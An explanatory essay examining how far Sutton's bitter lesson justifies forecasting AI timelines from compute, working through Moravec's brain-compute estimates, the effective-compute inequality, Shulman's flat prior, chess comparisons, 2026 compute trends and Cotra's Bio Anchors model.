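# How far the bitter lesson supports forecasting AI timelines from compute alone

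## What the bitter lesson claims and what a dated forecast also needs

The bitter lesson is the claim that, over the history of artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that exploit growing computing power have in the long run outperformed methods that build in what people know about a problem. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist and a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), made it in a two-page essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, in March 2019. Some forecasters go further than Sutton. They argue that if computing power drives AI and grows along a fairly regular curve, they should be able to use that curve to estimate roughly when machines will match people at most intellectual work. Other forecasters answer that the date also depends on better methods, which may arrive quickly, unevenly or at times no one can predict.

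Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system, or the capacity to perform them. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post about an earlier forecast. Training is the expensive stage in which a model acquires its abilities. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, the grant-maker Karnofsky describes it as trial and error on a massive scale. A speech-recognition model receives a recording, guesses the words, then receives the right answer, and after millions of rounds it transcribes reliably. Bigger models and harder tasks need more rounds or more compute per round. The algorithm specifies how the model is built and trained, including the shape of the network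 and the rule that adjusts it after each mistake. A better algorithm reaches the same ability with fewer operations. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sutton relies on a broader form, the exponential fall in the cost of a unit of computation.

### Sutton's argument

Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, using special hardware to examine enormous numbers of possible continuations. Most computer-chess researchers had been working on programs that drew on human understanding of the game, and by Sutton's account they took the result badly. They said brute force might have won this time, but it was not a general strategy and was not how people played. Go followed the same pattern some twenty years later. Researchers had put great effort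 into using human knowledge of the game to avoid search, and that effort proved useless once others applied search at scale. Learning also mattered in Go. A program that plays against itself can learn a value function, an estimate of how good each position is, without people supplying those estimates.

In the 1970s DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, sponsored a speech recognition competition in which some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, statistical models that infer an unseen sequence (the words) from a noisy one (the sound), and did far more computation. The statistical methods won, and over the following decades statistics came to dominate all of language processing. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, later relied even less on human knowledge and even more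 on computation. In computer vision, researchers once searched images for edges, simple solids or hand-designed local features. Modern networks keep little of this hand-designed structure beyond convolution, which applies one small filter across the whole image, and a few built-in invariances.

Sutton argues that able researchers kept backing the losing approach because they worked as though the compute available to them were constant. If it were, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system, and it does help at first. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more compute becomes available, and a system full of hand-built knowledge cannot make much use of it. In chess, a rule about when a king is safe helps about as much on a fast machine as on a slow one, while a search program looks further ahead on the fast machine and a learning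 program gets through more examples. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that can use more compute without any apparent limit.

Sutton's argument is persuasive as history, though it rests on four fields he picked for their prominence and doesn't count the general methods that used a lot of compute and failed. As a forecast it is incomplete, because it ranks kinds of method without giving a level of ability, the compute needed to reach it, or a year, though Sutton has offered dates elsewhere. When computers beat the world chess champion in 1997, someone who already accepted the lesson could have used it to predict that search and learning would eventually succeed at Go too, but not that this would take another twenty years.

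Sutton's account also depends on people discovering how to use compute. He writes that speech recognition improved when computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". People also had to find convolution and self-play. In a 2026 rereading of the essay, Econlib argues that scaling alone is unlikely to produce superintelligence, because GPT-4 required new techniques, such as training on human ratings of its answers, as well as more data. A reader, Brent Buckner, objected in a comment that a call for better general learning algorithms does not refute the bitter lesson. Buckner is right, but this limits the lesson's value for forecasting from compute alone. The lesson is compatible with any number of future discoveries, provided they are general, so it cannot be used to predict how long those discoveries will take.

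### The condition behind a date

In 2023, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, drew on Sutton's essay to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI whose effect on the world would match that of the Industrial Revolution. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* cites Sutton for the observation that impressive results came only after computing had become cheap enough for simple, "blind" techniques to work. To estimate a date, Epoch AI needed four further quantities that Sutton's essay does not provide: the compute required to train such a system, the growth of spending on the largest training runs, the improvement in hardware performance per dollar, and the rate of algorithmic progress.

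The four fit into one inequality. The target comes within reach in the first year t in which

C(t) × A(t) ≥ R

Here C(t) is physical compute, the FLOP that a developer can put into the largest training run of year t. A(t) is algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. It equals 1 in the base year and 4 once new methods reach the same result with a quarter of the FLOP. R is the compute requirement, the FLOP needed to train the target system with the methods of the base year. The product on the left is effective compute.

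Forecasters write the condition in slightly different ways. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* splits physical compute into the dollars invested and the FLOP each dollar buys. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) puts those two factors and A on the left, and illustrates A by saying that one FLOP spent with 2025 software might be worth ten spent with 2020 software. Whatever the notation, A and R must share a base year. A forecaster who lowers R because methods have improved since 2020, and also multiplies C by that improvement, counts the same progress twice.

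A compute-only forecaster holds A at 1 and takes R as known, so the date depends on C alone. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued this way in the 1988 book *Mind Children*. As Yudkowsky (2021) retells it in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, read off a graph when supercomputers would match it, and arrived at about 2010. Moravec compared running speeds, while later forecasters mostly compare the compute needed for training, but the form of the inference is the same.

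An example shows how the choice about A changes a date. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, known as Bio Anchors, put the median requirement for human-level AI at 10³⁵ FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. GPT-3 had used 10²³, so the gap is twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Astral Codex Ten also reports Epoch AI figures that physical compute for frontier training grows by a factor of 3.6 each year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

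The waiting time is the gap in orders of magnitude divided by the orders of magnitude gained per year. Compute growing 3.6-fold a year gains log₁₀(3.6), or 0.556, orders annually, so a gap of twelve orders takes 21.6 years to close. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows 3.6 × 3 = 10.8-fold, or 1.033 orders, and the wait falls to 11.6 years. Counting from 2020, including algorithms moves the forecast from the early 2040s to the early 2030s, with the same hardware and target. The rate of algorithmic progress is disputed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of around ten times a year, which would close the gap in 7.7 years with the same growth in compute.

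### The premises that the essay does not supply

For any of these dates to follow, the growth of compute has to be predictable. Sutton expects more compute because it keeps getting cheaper, but that covers only one of the two factors in C. The other factor, spending, depends on investors and can't outgrow the economy forever. The Epoch AI model caps the largest training run at a small share of world output, with a default range for the cap of about 0.014% to 1.5%. Davidson expects growth to slow for a related reason. A developer can quickly raise the compute in its largest run for a while by claiming a bigger fraction of the world's AI chips, but that fraction can't keep rising. In a simple version of Davidson's model, effective compute in the largest run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and about 0.4 later. Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take 17 years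 at the first rate and 30 at the second.

Physical construction may also slow the growth of compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that delays accumulate as projects grow. Developers could still expand training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by shifting capacity towards training, but growth would then have to slow. Less compute would also mean fewer experiments, and so perhaps slower algorithmic progress, in which case C and A would slow together. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this dependence using the time horizon, which the research organisation METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

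The forecaster also has to know R, which is very uncertain. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, starts from the computing power of the human brain and asks how much training a neural network of comparable size would need. The median answer ranges from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long a model must act before it can learn whether it acted well. Cotra found every value from one second to several years plausible. In the worked example, each order of magnitude in R moves the date by 1.8 years if only compute grows, and by just under one year if algorithms improve too. The full range of seven orders therefore moves the date by 12.6 years in the first case and 6.8 in the second. Faster algorithmic progress makes the forecast less sensitive to errors in R, though that progress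 is itself hard to measure.

Epoch AI tried to estimate the compute needed without using the brain as a reference. Its researchers took the measured relation between a language model's compute and its errors, and extrapolated to the point at which a judge would need a text at least as long as a scientific paper to tell the model's work from an expert's. They reasoned that a machine whose papers nobody can tell from a mathematician's must be at least as competent as the mathematician. They estimated that this would take less than about 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. This is a soft upper bound, since there may be ways to reach the same competence with less compute than imitating people requires. Putting this bound into the condition gives a year by which the target should be in reach, though the actual year could be much earlier.

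Finally, suitable methods must exist by the time the compute does. Davidson explicitly assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI (artificial general intelligence, here AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional) with the ideas of 2020, given two to five years for experts to experiment with it, and that later ideas only reduce that amount. If 2020 methods would have failed at any scale, R has no finite value and no growth in C satisfies the condition. Karnofsky raises a more practical version of the worry. Someone has to arrange for a model to make a huge number of attempts at the task it is meant to learn, and for a task like original scientific research that could be prohibitively hard, however many chips the developer owns.

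Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, doubts the form of the inequality C(t) × A(t) ≥ R as well as its inputs. In his version, the timing of AGI depends on the available compute, the state of knowledge about cognition and algorithms, and a function that gives the compute needed at each state of knowledge. Only the available compute can be read off a graph. The inequality replaces the unknown function with R/A(t), so the compute needed falls smoothly as A grows. Yudkowsky's function might instead fall by many orders of magnitude after a single discovery.

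Forecasters disagree about how much of this to accept. Some treat compute as the main input and expect methods to follow once the hardware exists, so they think trends in hardware and spending nearly determine the date. Others add algorithmic progress as a steady multiplier. They think it can be measured and extrapolated much as compute can, and that a forecast without it predicts too late a date. A third group expects that an insight is missing. They think the target may depend on a method nobody has found yet, and that hardware trends can't predict when it will be found.

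## The case for compute as the main input

When Hans Moravec began working on robot vision in the early 1970s, most AI researchers thought their computers were already fast enough. John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Moravec's doctoral adviser, held that existing machines could support human-level intelligence and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time, which is a small part of what a nervous system does. If intelligence takes that much computation, slow computers hold AI back, and researchers could use an estimate of the brain's computation to estimate when computers will be fast enough.

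### From the retina to the brain

Moravec needed a piece of nervous tissue whose job a computer program could also do, and chose the retina. Besides sensing light, the retina detects edges and motion before anything reaches the brain. It does this for about a million small patches of the image, roughly ten times a second. From robot vision, Moravec knew that an efficient program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

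1,000,000 patches × 10 detections per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec scaled this up to the whole brain by counting neurons. He multiplied by about ten thousand and got 10¹³ operations per second, and he repeated both figures in *The Universal Robot* (1991). In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina and probably do more work each. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so his estimate rose to 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

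Moravec checked the new estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to do the same, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so he took the closeness of their chess match as support for the estimate. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have been just as plausible.

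The estimate also drew criticism in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, an exchange that the economist Robin Hanson (1998) opened. Another commentator, Anders Sandberg, doubted that the retina, a flat and highly optimised tissue, could represent the rest of the brain. Sandberg counted signals between groups of cortical neurons and got 10¹⁶ a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. But even an error of that size has a limited effect on a forecast. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every year, as Moravec believed it was doing in the late 1990s, hardware makes up the difference in under seven years, or in about thirteen if each doubling takes two years.

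Moravec estimated the date by extending a graph of how much computing power $1,000 had bought since 1900. An AI program in 1998 could use about 500 MIPS, so matching the brain would take 200,000 times as much, or between 17 and 18 doublings. On the graph, computing power had doubled every two years in the decades after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, computers would match the brain in about 2033, 2024 and 2016 respectively. Moravec settled on the 2020s.

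### What Moravec dated

In *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would have the brain's computing power before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. Yudkowsky and other critics treat 2010 as Moravec's forecast for AI, and the *Timeline of AI timelines* lists it that way. Moravec's defenders reply that he was predicting when the hardware would be affordable and expected AI to come later.

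The defenders are right that the 2010 date for supercomputers didn't matter much. In the 1998 paper, Moravec wrote that the biggest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power and would pass it in about a decade. But he saw no reason to tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine imitating one person when millions of people were available. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

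But Moravec also predicted when AI itself would arrive. In the opening line of *Mind Children*, as quoted by Kirkus Reviews, he said that robots with human intelligence would be common "within fifty years", or by 2038. The book also has a forty-year timetable, ending in 2028, though the description published by the Social Science Research Council applies it to hardware. In the 1998 paper, he compared advancing computers to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills. Arithmetic was already under water, chess was going under, and the highest peaks, such as social interaction and hand-eye coordination, would follow within another half century, or by about 2048. A year later, in *Rise of the Robots*, he expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

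Taken together, the texts place AI between the late 2030s and the late 2040s, with cheap hardware arriving by about 2030. Moravec was sometimes less careful. In the 1998 exchange he spoke of "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020", and in 2004 he recalled the 1988 forecast as a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030, although the book forecasts a $1,000 machine by 2030. Still, none of these passages dates human-level AI to 2010. The gap of roughly ten to twenty years between cheap hardware and AI leaves some time for programming, but Moravec didn't derive it from any measurement of how fast methods improve, so the date still rests on the hardware trend.

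### Computing power as the pacing factor

That gap stays short only if methods follow soon after hardware. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, wrote that the growth of computing power sets the pace for the arrival of intelligent machines. But computers had become about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, and AI had not improved to match.

Moravec answered that AI researchers hadn't been using the faster computers. As their funding shrank, they moved from the largest machines of the 1950s to medium-sized ones and then to workstations. Each move lowered the cost but left the power near 1 MIPS. After 1990 the power available to an AI program doubled every year, and long-stalled projects began to work. A vision program could follow a white line at 1 MIPS and a road at 100. Programs for reading printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters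 at 10 MIPS, but past 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typestyles from examples. Sutton described much the same pattern twenty years later.

Hanson suspected that Moravec had picked favourable cases. Many researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because those fields seemed limited by computing power, and had worked instead on problems that seemed limited by knowledge, where faster hardware might not help. Moravec replied that these researchers had mistaken conscious thought for all of thought, and that the unconscious part needs trillions of operations a second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether anyone would acquire that knowledge as fast as hardware improved, and Moravec conceded that in extreme cases other bottlenecks would matter.

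Moravec built a small model to explain his intuition. It starts with 1,000 researchers, who each cost $100,000 a year and use a 100-MIPS computer that costs the same. The price of computing halves every year and AI needs 100 million MIPS, so the researchers succeed in year 20. If their employer dismisses half of them and spends the money on computers for the others, the hardware is ready in year 19. With only ten researchers left, each with a $10 million supercomputer, it is ready in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, because many discoveries depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson pointed out that the model was incomplete without a production function, an equation giving the rate of discoveries for any combination of computers and researchers. Lacking one, Moravec had assumed that 1,000 people would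 finish on time.

Moravec assumed that robots would match human and animal skills once their computers matched the brain's power, and he based this on evolution. The human brain is only about 1,000 times the size of a mouse's, and natural selection covered that difference through small steps, each useful in itself. Moravec thought engineers could find similar steps by trial and error, and they could also look at the biological answer. He wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that he would be proved wrong if some human or animal skill still eluded robots after their computers had matched the whole brain. Researchers would then have to look for an ability that brains have and computers lack. He saw no evidence for such a "missing principle" in 1999, but by his own figures no robot then had nearly enough computing power for the test.

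Moravec didn't foresee that neural networks would work best. In 1998 he told Sandberg that more specialised designs seemed much superior to them for robots. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of a recent interview, reports that he had expected advanced AI to consist of custom-designed modules and was surprised by the success of neural networks. This helps the case for compute, since it means a forecaster can be roughly right about the hardware without knowing which algorithm will use it, but it doesn't help estimate how long finding that algorithm will take.

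### Sutton's dated forecast

Moravec's graph also appears twice in the slides for Sutton's talk *Creating Human-level AI*, under the label "the computational megatrend". The slides show computer power per $1,000 doubling every 18 months. Sutton gave human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance of never arriving.

The slides are undated, but the talk most likely dates from 2014 or 2015, about four years before *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton plotted the strength of Go programs up to 2014 and described deep learning, which he dated from 2012 in object recognition, as having succeeded "in the last 2-3 years". He also projected a computer world champion at Go in 2025, a forecast he would have had no reason to make after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in March 2016.

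Sutton thought computing was the trend to watch, but his estimate of the dates was very wide. He called the probabilities an educated guess and gave no calculation leading from the graph to the dates. His own plan for building AI was to have robots learn from a stream of sensor data, which required solving what he called "a key technical problem". No method yet existed that would let a learner improve efficiently and continuously, including from behaviour that differs from the behaviour it is trying to evaluate.

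### Shulman's argument and the flat prior

In 2021 Carl Shulman, who researches the prospects of advanced AI, defended this way of forecasting in a reply to Yudkowsky. He treated AI progress as the product of three inputs: compute, research labour and time. Compute contributes directly, when a bigger model performs better, and indirectly, when researchers can run more experiments. Ideally a forecaster would model all three inputs, but compute has grown by many orders of magnitude and labour by only a few. A field that expands from 100 researchers to 10,000 grows by two orders of magnitude, while on Moravec's figures the computing power available to an AI program grew by 2.7 orders between 1990 and 1998 alone. Shulman concluded that compute deserves most of the modelling effort because it has changed the most.

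One critic objected that this compares the wrong quantities, because the number of researchers determines how fast algorithms improve, not how good they are. Ten researchers who each find one improvement a year will have found a hundred after a decade, even if their number never grows. The objection is correct, so we can't tell from the growth rates of the inputs how much each has contributed. Shulman replied that experiments running old and new software on old and new hardware provide more direct evidence. He interpreted them as showing that hardware contributed more, especially if it also gets credit for the software improvements it made possible.

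Shulman's argument about dates doesn't require a precise estimate of the compute requirement, R. A forecaster can start by assuming that R is equally likely to fall in each factor of ten within some range, which is called a flat prior over orders of magnitude. The limits of the range come from evidence about the brain and evolution. Shulman thought it unlikely that a system smaller than an insect's brain would amount to AGI. At the upper end, evolution produced human intelligence with a finite amount of computation, so requirements far above that amount are also implausible.

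Suppose a forecaster in 2020 puts the floor at 10²³ FLOP, the compute used for GPT-3, and the ceiling at 10⁴¹. The range covers 18 orders of magnitude, each with a probability of 1/18, or 5.6%. The chance of reaching R in a given year is then 5.6% multiplied by the orders of magnitude that compute gains that year. The table compares the 3.6-fold annual growth in frontier training compute from the previous section with a slower pace of one doubling every two years. Algorithms stay fixed in both rows.

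| Growth of compute | Orders of magnitude per year | Chance of reaching R per year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold a year | 0.56 | 3.1% | 31% |
| Doubling every two years | 0.15 | 0.8% | 8% |

AGI is therefore almost four times as likely to arrive during ten years of rapid growth as during ten years at the slower pace. Shulman used this reasoning to argue that forecasters should concentrate probability on the years of rapid scale-up, when developers are covering much of the remaining range. If developers get through those years without reaching AGI and growth then slows, the annual chance should fall. In the example, if the first 5.6 orders of magnitude have not been enough by 2030, 12.4 remain. At the slower pace, the annual chance from then on is 1.2%, down from 3.1%, even though the range has narrowed.

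The results depend heavily on the ceiling. Lowering it from 10⁴¹ to 10³⁵ FLOP leaves only 12 orders of magnitude and raises the chance for the first ten years from 31% to 46%. The flat prior also gives every tenfold increase in compute the same chance of being enough, which is reasonable only if researchers will have learned to use the extra compute by the time they have it. Someone who doubts this should set aside some probability that no amount of compute is enough with the methods available, as Sutton did by giving 10% to "never".

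### Twenty years of chess

Chess allows a direct comparison of hardware and software because programs from different years can play each other on the same machine. In the 2021 discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used measurements by Hippke to compare Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship, with Stockfish 8, an engine from about twenty years later. He avoided newer engines that evaluate positions with a neural network because training the network also takes compute, which would have made the comparison less clear.

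With the modern software, a team could have won in 1995 using about 50 times less compute than the winner, and with modern hardware it could have won while spending over 1,000 times less on compute. By this measure, software contributed about 1.7 orders of magnitude and hardware at least 3, so hardware accounted for most of the improvement, as Shulman's argument would suggest.

The answer reverses if the target is the best play of 2015 instead of 1995. A fixed chess program gains less and less from each doubling of compute, so the old program would need an enormous amount of compute to match the new one. Nobody could have scaled Fritz up to the 2015 standard, so almost all the credit for reaching it goes to better software. A commenter suggested that, in general, every algorithm has a range within which more compute helps, and returns fall steeply beyond it. On this view, a new algorithm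 may be only slightly better within the old one's range but can keep improving beyond it.

Forecasters who want to date AGI are asking about a level of ability that no machine has reached, so their problem is closer to the 2015 comparison. They can't assume that today's software will keep improving with more compute until it reaches that level. The chess result still leaves Shulman a reasonable defence, because new algorithms often work poorly on old machines, and much of programmers' work is adapting software to new hardware. If they adapt it promptly, compute can still determine how fast performance improves, even though reaching the final level takes better software. The twenty-year comparison doesn't show how promptly they adapted it.

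### Projecting compute

However much compute contributes to AI progress, it helps forecasters little unless it is easier to predict than that progress. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This growth is regular enough to make extrapolation attractive, but in 2023 the rate was about sixfold. Over three years, the 2023 rate would multiply quarterly sales by 216 and the later rate by about 16, so a forecaster who extrapolated from 2023 would have been wrong by more than a factor of ten within that time.

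The supply of chips also limits how long training runs can keep growing at their recent pace. If the largest run grows 3.6-fold a year while the world's supply grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of that supply must rise by 44% a year, or tenfold in a little over six years. As Davidson pointed out, the share can't keep rising, so the largest run's growth must eventually slow towards that of supply. At 2.5-fold a year, the gap of twelve orders of magnitude in the previous section's example takes 30 years to close, compared with 21.6 at 3.6-fold.

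Which measure of compute a forecaster should project depends on what the chips will be used for. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown much faster than chip sales, largely because newer chips suit that work better (*Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...*). It expects this growth to slow. Electricity is a further constraint. The largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. With the same chips, a site with 100 times the compute would need about 95 gigawatts, roughly the output of 95 large nuclear reactors. Better chips will reduce that figure, but a forecaster then has to predict how much better they will be.

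Spending is harder to project than hardware, and Moravec largely left it out. He told Hanson's fellow commentator David Villa that a crash programme would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars, that too few people saw the need for one, and that waiting for cheaper computers was the better plan. He hoped that mass-market robots would take off and attract far more investment than any government programme, but his dates still followed the price of computing. Companies have since invested heavily in AI, which is one reason compute for AI has grown faster than hardware prices alone would have allowed. Epoch AI's model caps spending on a single training run, and once spending reaches the cap, most further growth in compute has to come from better hardware. The default range for the cap spans a factor of about 100.

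Investors may also lose confidence long before developers reach any such limit. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*). Reuters described worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and the political prospects for building data centres (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*). The main index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*). Falling share prices can make new data centres harder to finance, though chips already installed stay in place. Epoch AI's sales figures stop in mid-2026, so they don't cover any effect of the sell-off on orders.

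Suppose growth in compute fell from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year for three years and then recovered. Compute would end up about two-thirds of an order of magnitude behind the earlier trend, a delay of around 20 months. The seven orders of magnitude between Cotra's lowest and highest median requirements take more than 17 years to cross at 2.5-fold growth. A fall in investment on this scale would therefore shift the forecast noticeably, but by much less than the uncertainty about how much compute AGI needs.

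## The case for adding algorithms as a steady multiplier

Like Moravec, Ajeya Cotra based her forecast, Bio Anchors, on compute, but she let the compute requirement fall every year as methods improved. Cotra writes in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that she began the project in about May 2019, two months after Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson*, and finished it a month after GPT-3's release.

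### The anchors

Cotra first asked how much compute a developer would need to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. She answered in six ways, which she called anchors because each one takes a biological quantity as its starting point. Three of them start from the brain's computing power. A colleague, Joe Carlsmith, had put this at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). Cotra took 10¹⁵ as the central figure and raised it to 10¹⁶ for a machine, because she judged the network designs of 2020 somewhat less efficient than the brain. She then applied a formula:

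training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the computation the model performs per second of experience, 10¹⁶ FLOP. H is the effective horizon length, the number of seconds of experience before the model gets feedback. K × P^0.8 is the number of stretches of experience, each H seconds long, that the model needs. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, which Cotra put at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the synapses in a brain. K is a constant estimated from existing models. Because of the exponent, a model with twice the parameters needs about 1.7 times as many stretches.

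The horizon greatly affects the result. A model that answers customer-service calls gets feedback within minutes, and Cotra thought that a significant part of its training would be learning to write sensible English, where each word is a training example. A model that has to pick up unfamiliar skills as people do might need practice at learning things over months, and each example would take months of computation. Cotra divided horizons into short, medium and long, and treated each as a separate anchor.

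For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP a second by the billion or so seconds of a childhood, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP, and centred her estimate about three orders of magnitude higher. The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. For the evolution anchor, she added up the computation in every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm and performed 10⁴ FLOP a second. With 10²¹ individuals alive at any time over 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

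The weights in the table are Cotra's probabilities that each anchor describes the smallest amount of compute that would have been enough.

| Anchor | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | between the short and long estimates | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
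| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | none | 10% |

Cotra chose the weights by judgement. She considered the long-horizon network a cautious default and gave an 80% chance that it or something needing less compute would work, though she could see how someone might say a third. Her case for giving only a 10% chance to needing more compute than the evolution anchor is stronger. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Cotra estimates that the animal world performs more computation than that every second, so if machine learning were as wasteful as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a tiny jellyfish.

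She also reasoned that if 10²³ FLOP were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, so she gave no probability to lower values and discounted those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime anchor and 10% in the short-horizon one. The argument was sensible at the time, though it assumes that companies would have recognised the opportunity.

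### From a requirement to a date

A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so a training run of 10³⁵ FLOP would have cost 10¹⁸ dollars, far more than the world produces in a year. Cotra projected three trends to estimate when someone could afford it. Hadshar (2023) quotes her reasoning about them at length in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

The first trend is the price of compute, which Cotra expected to halve every 2.5 years. The price had recently been falling more slowly, but the older, faster trend had lasted through more than one change of hardware. She thought the projection was fairly solid until about 2040 and much shakier after that.

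Cotra expected spending on a single training run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and $100 billion by 2040. She reasoned that by 2040 a large company could raise hundreds of billions for a transformative project, and that a whole project costs two to ten times as much as the compute for its final run. After that, she capped spending on a run at 1% of the largest country's annual output, which she assumed would grow by 3% a year. For comparison, the Apollo programme over its four peak years cost about 3.6% of one year's American output.

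Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the compute requirement roughly every two to three years. The rate varies by anchor, because an anchor that already implies a low requirement leaves less room for improvement. Hadshar gives the slowest halving time as 3.5 years.

To see how these combine in a simplified calculation, suppose that better algorithms halve the compute requirement every three years under all the anchors, and that the spending cap is about half a trillion dollars in 2050.

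| | 2025 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion | $100 billion | $500 billion |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 4.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Physical compute (FLOP) | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10³² |
| Gain from algorithms since 2020 | 3 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Effective compute (FLOP) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 × 10³² | 2 × 10³⁵ |

By 2050, effective compute has just passed the median requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP, so the chance that someone can afford the run is about even. The full model, which treats each anchor separately, gives nearly the same result. It puts the probability that the necessary compute will be affordable at 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra's own median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050.

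In the table, algorithms contribute less than the other trends. A million-dollar run at 2020 prices buys 10²³ FLOP, and effective compute grows from there by a little over twelve orders of magnitude in thirty years. Spending accounts for 5.7 of them, cheaper hardware for 3.6 and algorithms for 3. But the date when effective compute reaches 10³⁵ FLOP still depends heavily on algorithms. In the same calculation, it is about 2070 with no algorithmic progress and about 2040 if algorithms halve the compute required every 16 months.

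### Where uncertainty about algorithms enters

Bio Anchors includes a lot of uncertainty about algorithms, but nearly all of it concerns what the methods of 2020 could have done with enough compute. This uncertainty is reflected in the spread between anchors, the width of each anchor's distribution and the 10% probability that Cotra reserved for requirements above all of them. How fast later methods will improve on those of 2020 is a separate uncertainty, but she used a single halving time for each anchor, which shifts its wide distribution towards lower compute at a fixed rate.

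Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. A second study, of six fields of computing, suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, but she relied on Paul Christiano's reading of it and did not examine it in detail. She then slowed the rate because researchers can work directly on an image benchmark but cannot yet measure progress towards a transformative model, and because such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Both reasons are plausible, but neither is enough to determine how large the adjustment should be. Hadshar estimates that Cotra lengthened the halving times by a factor of about 1.7.

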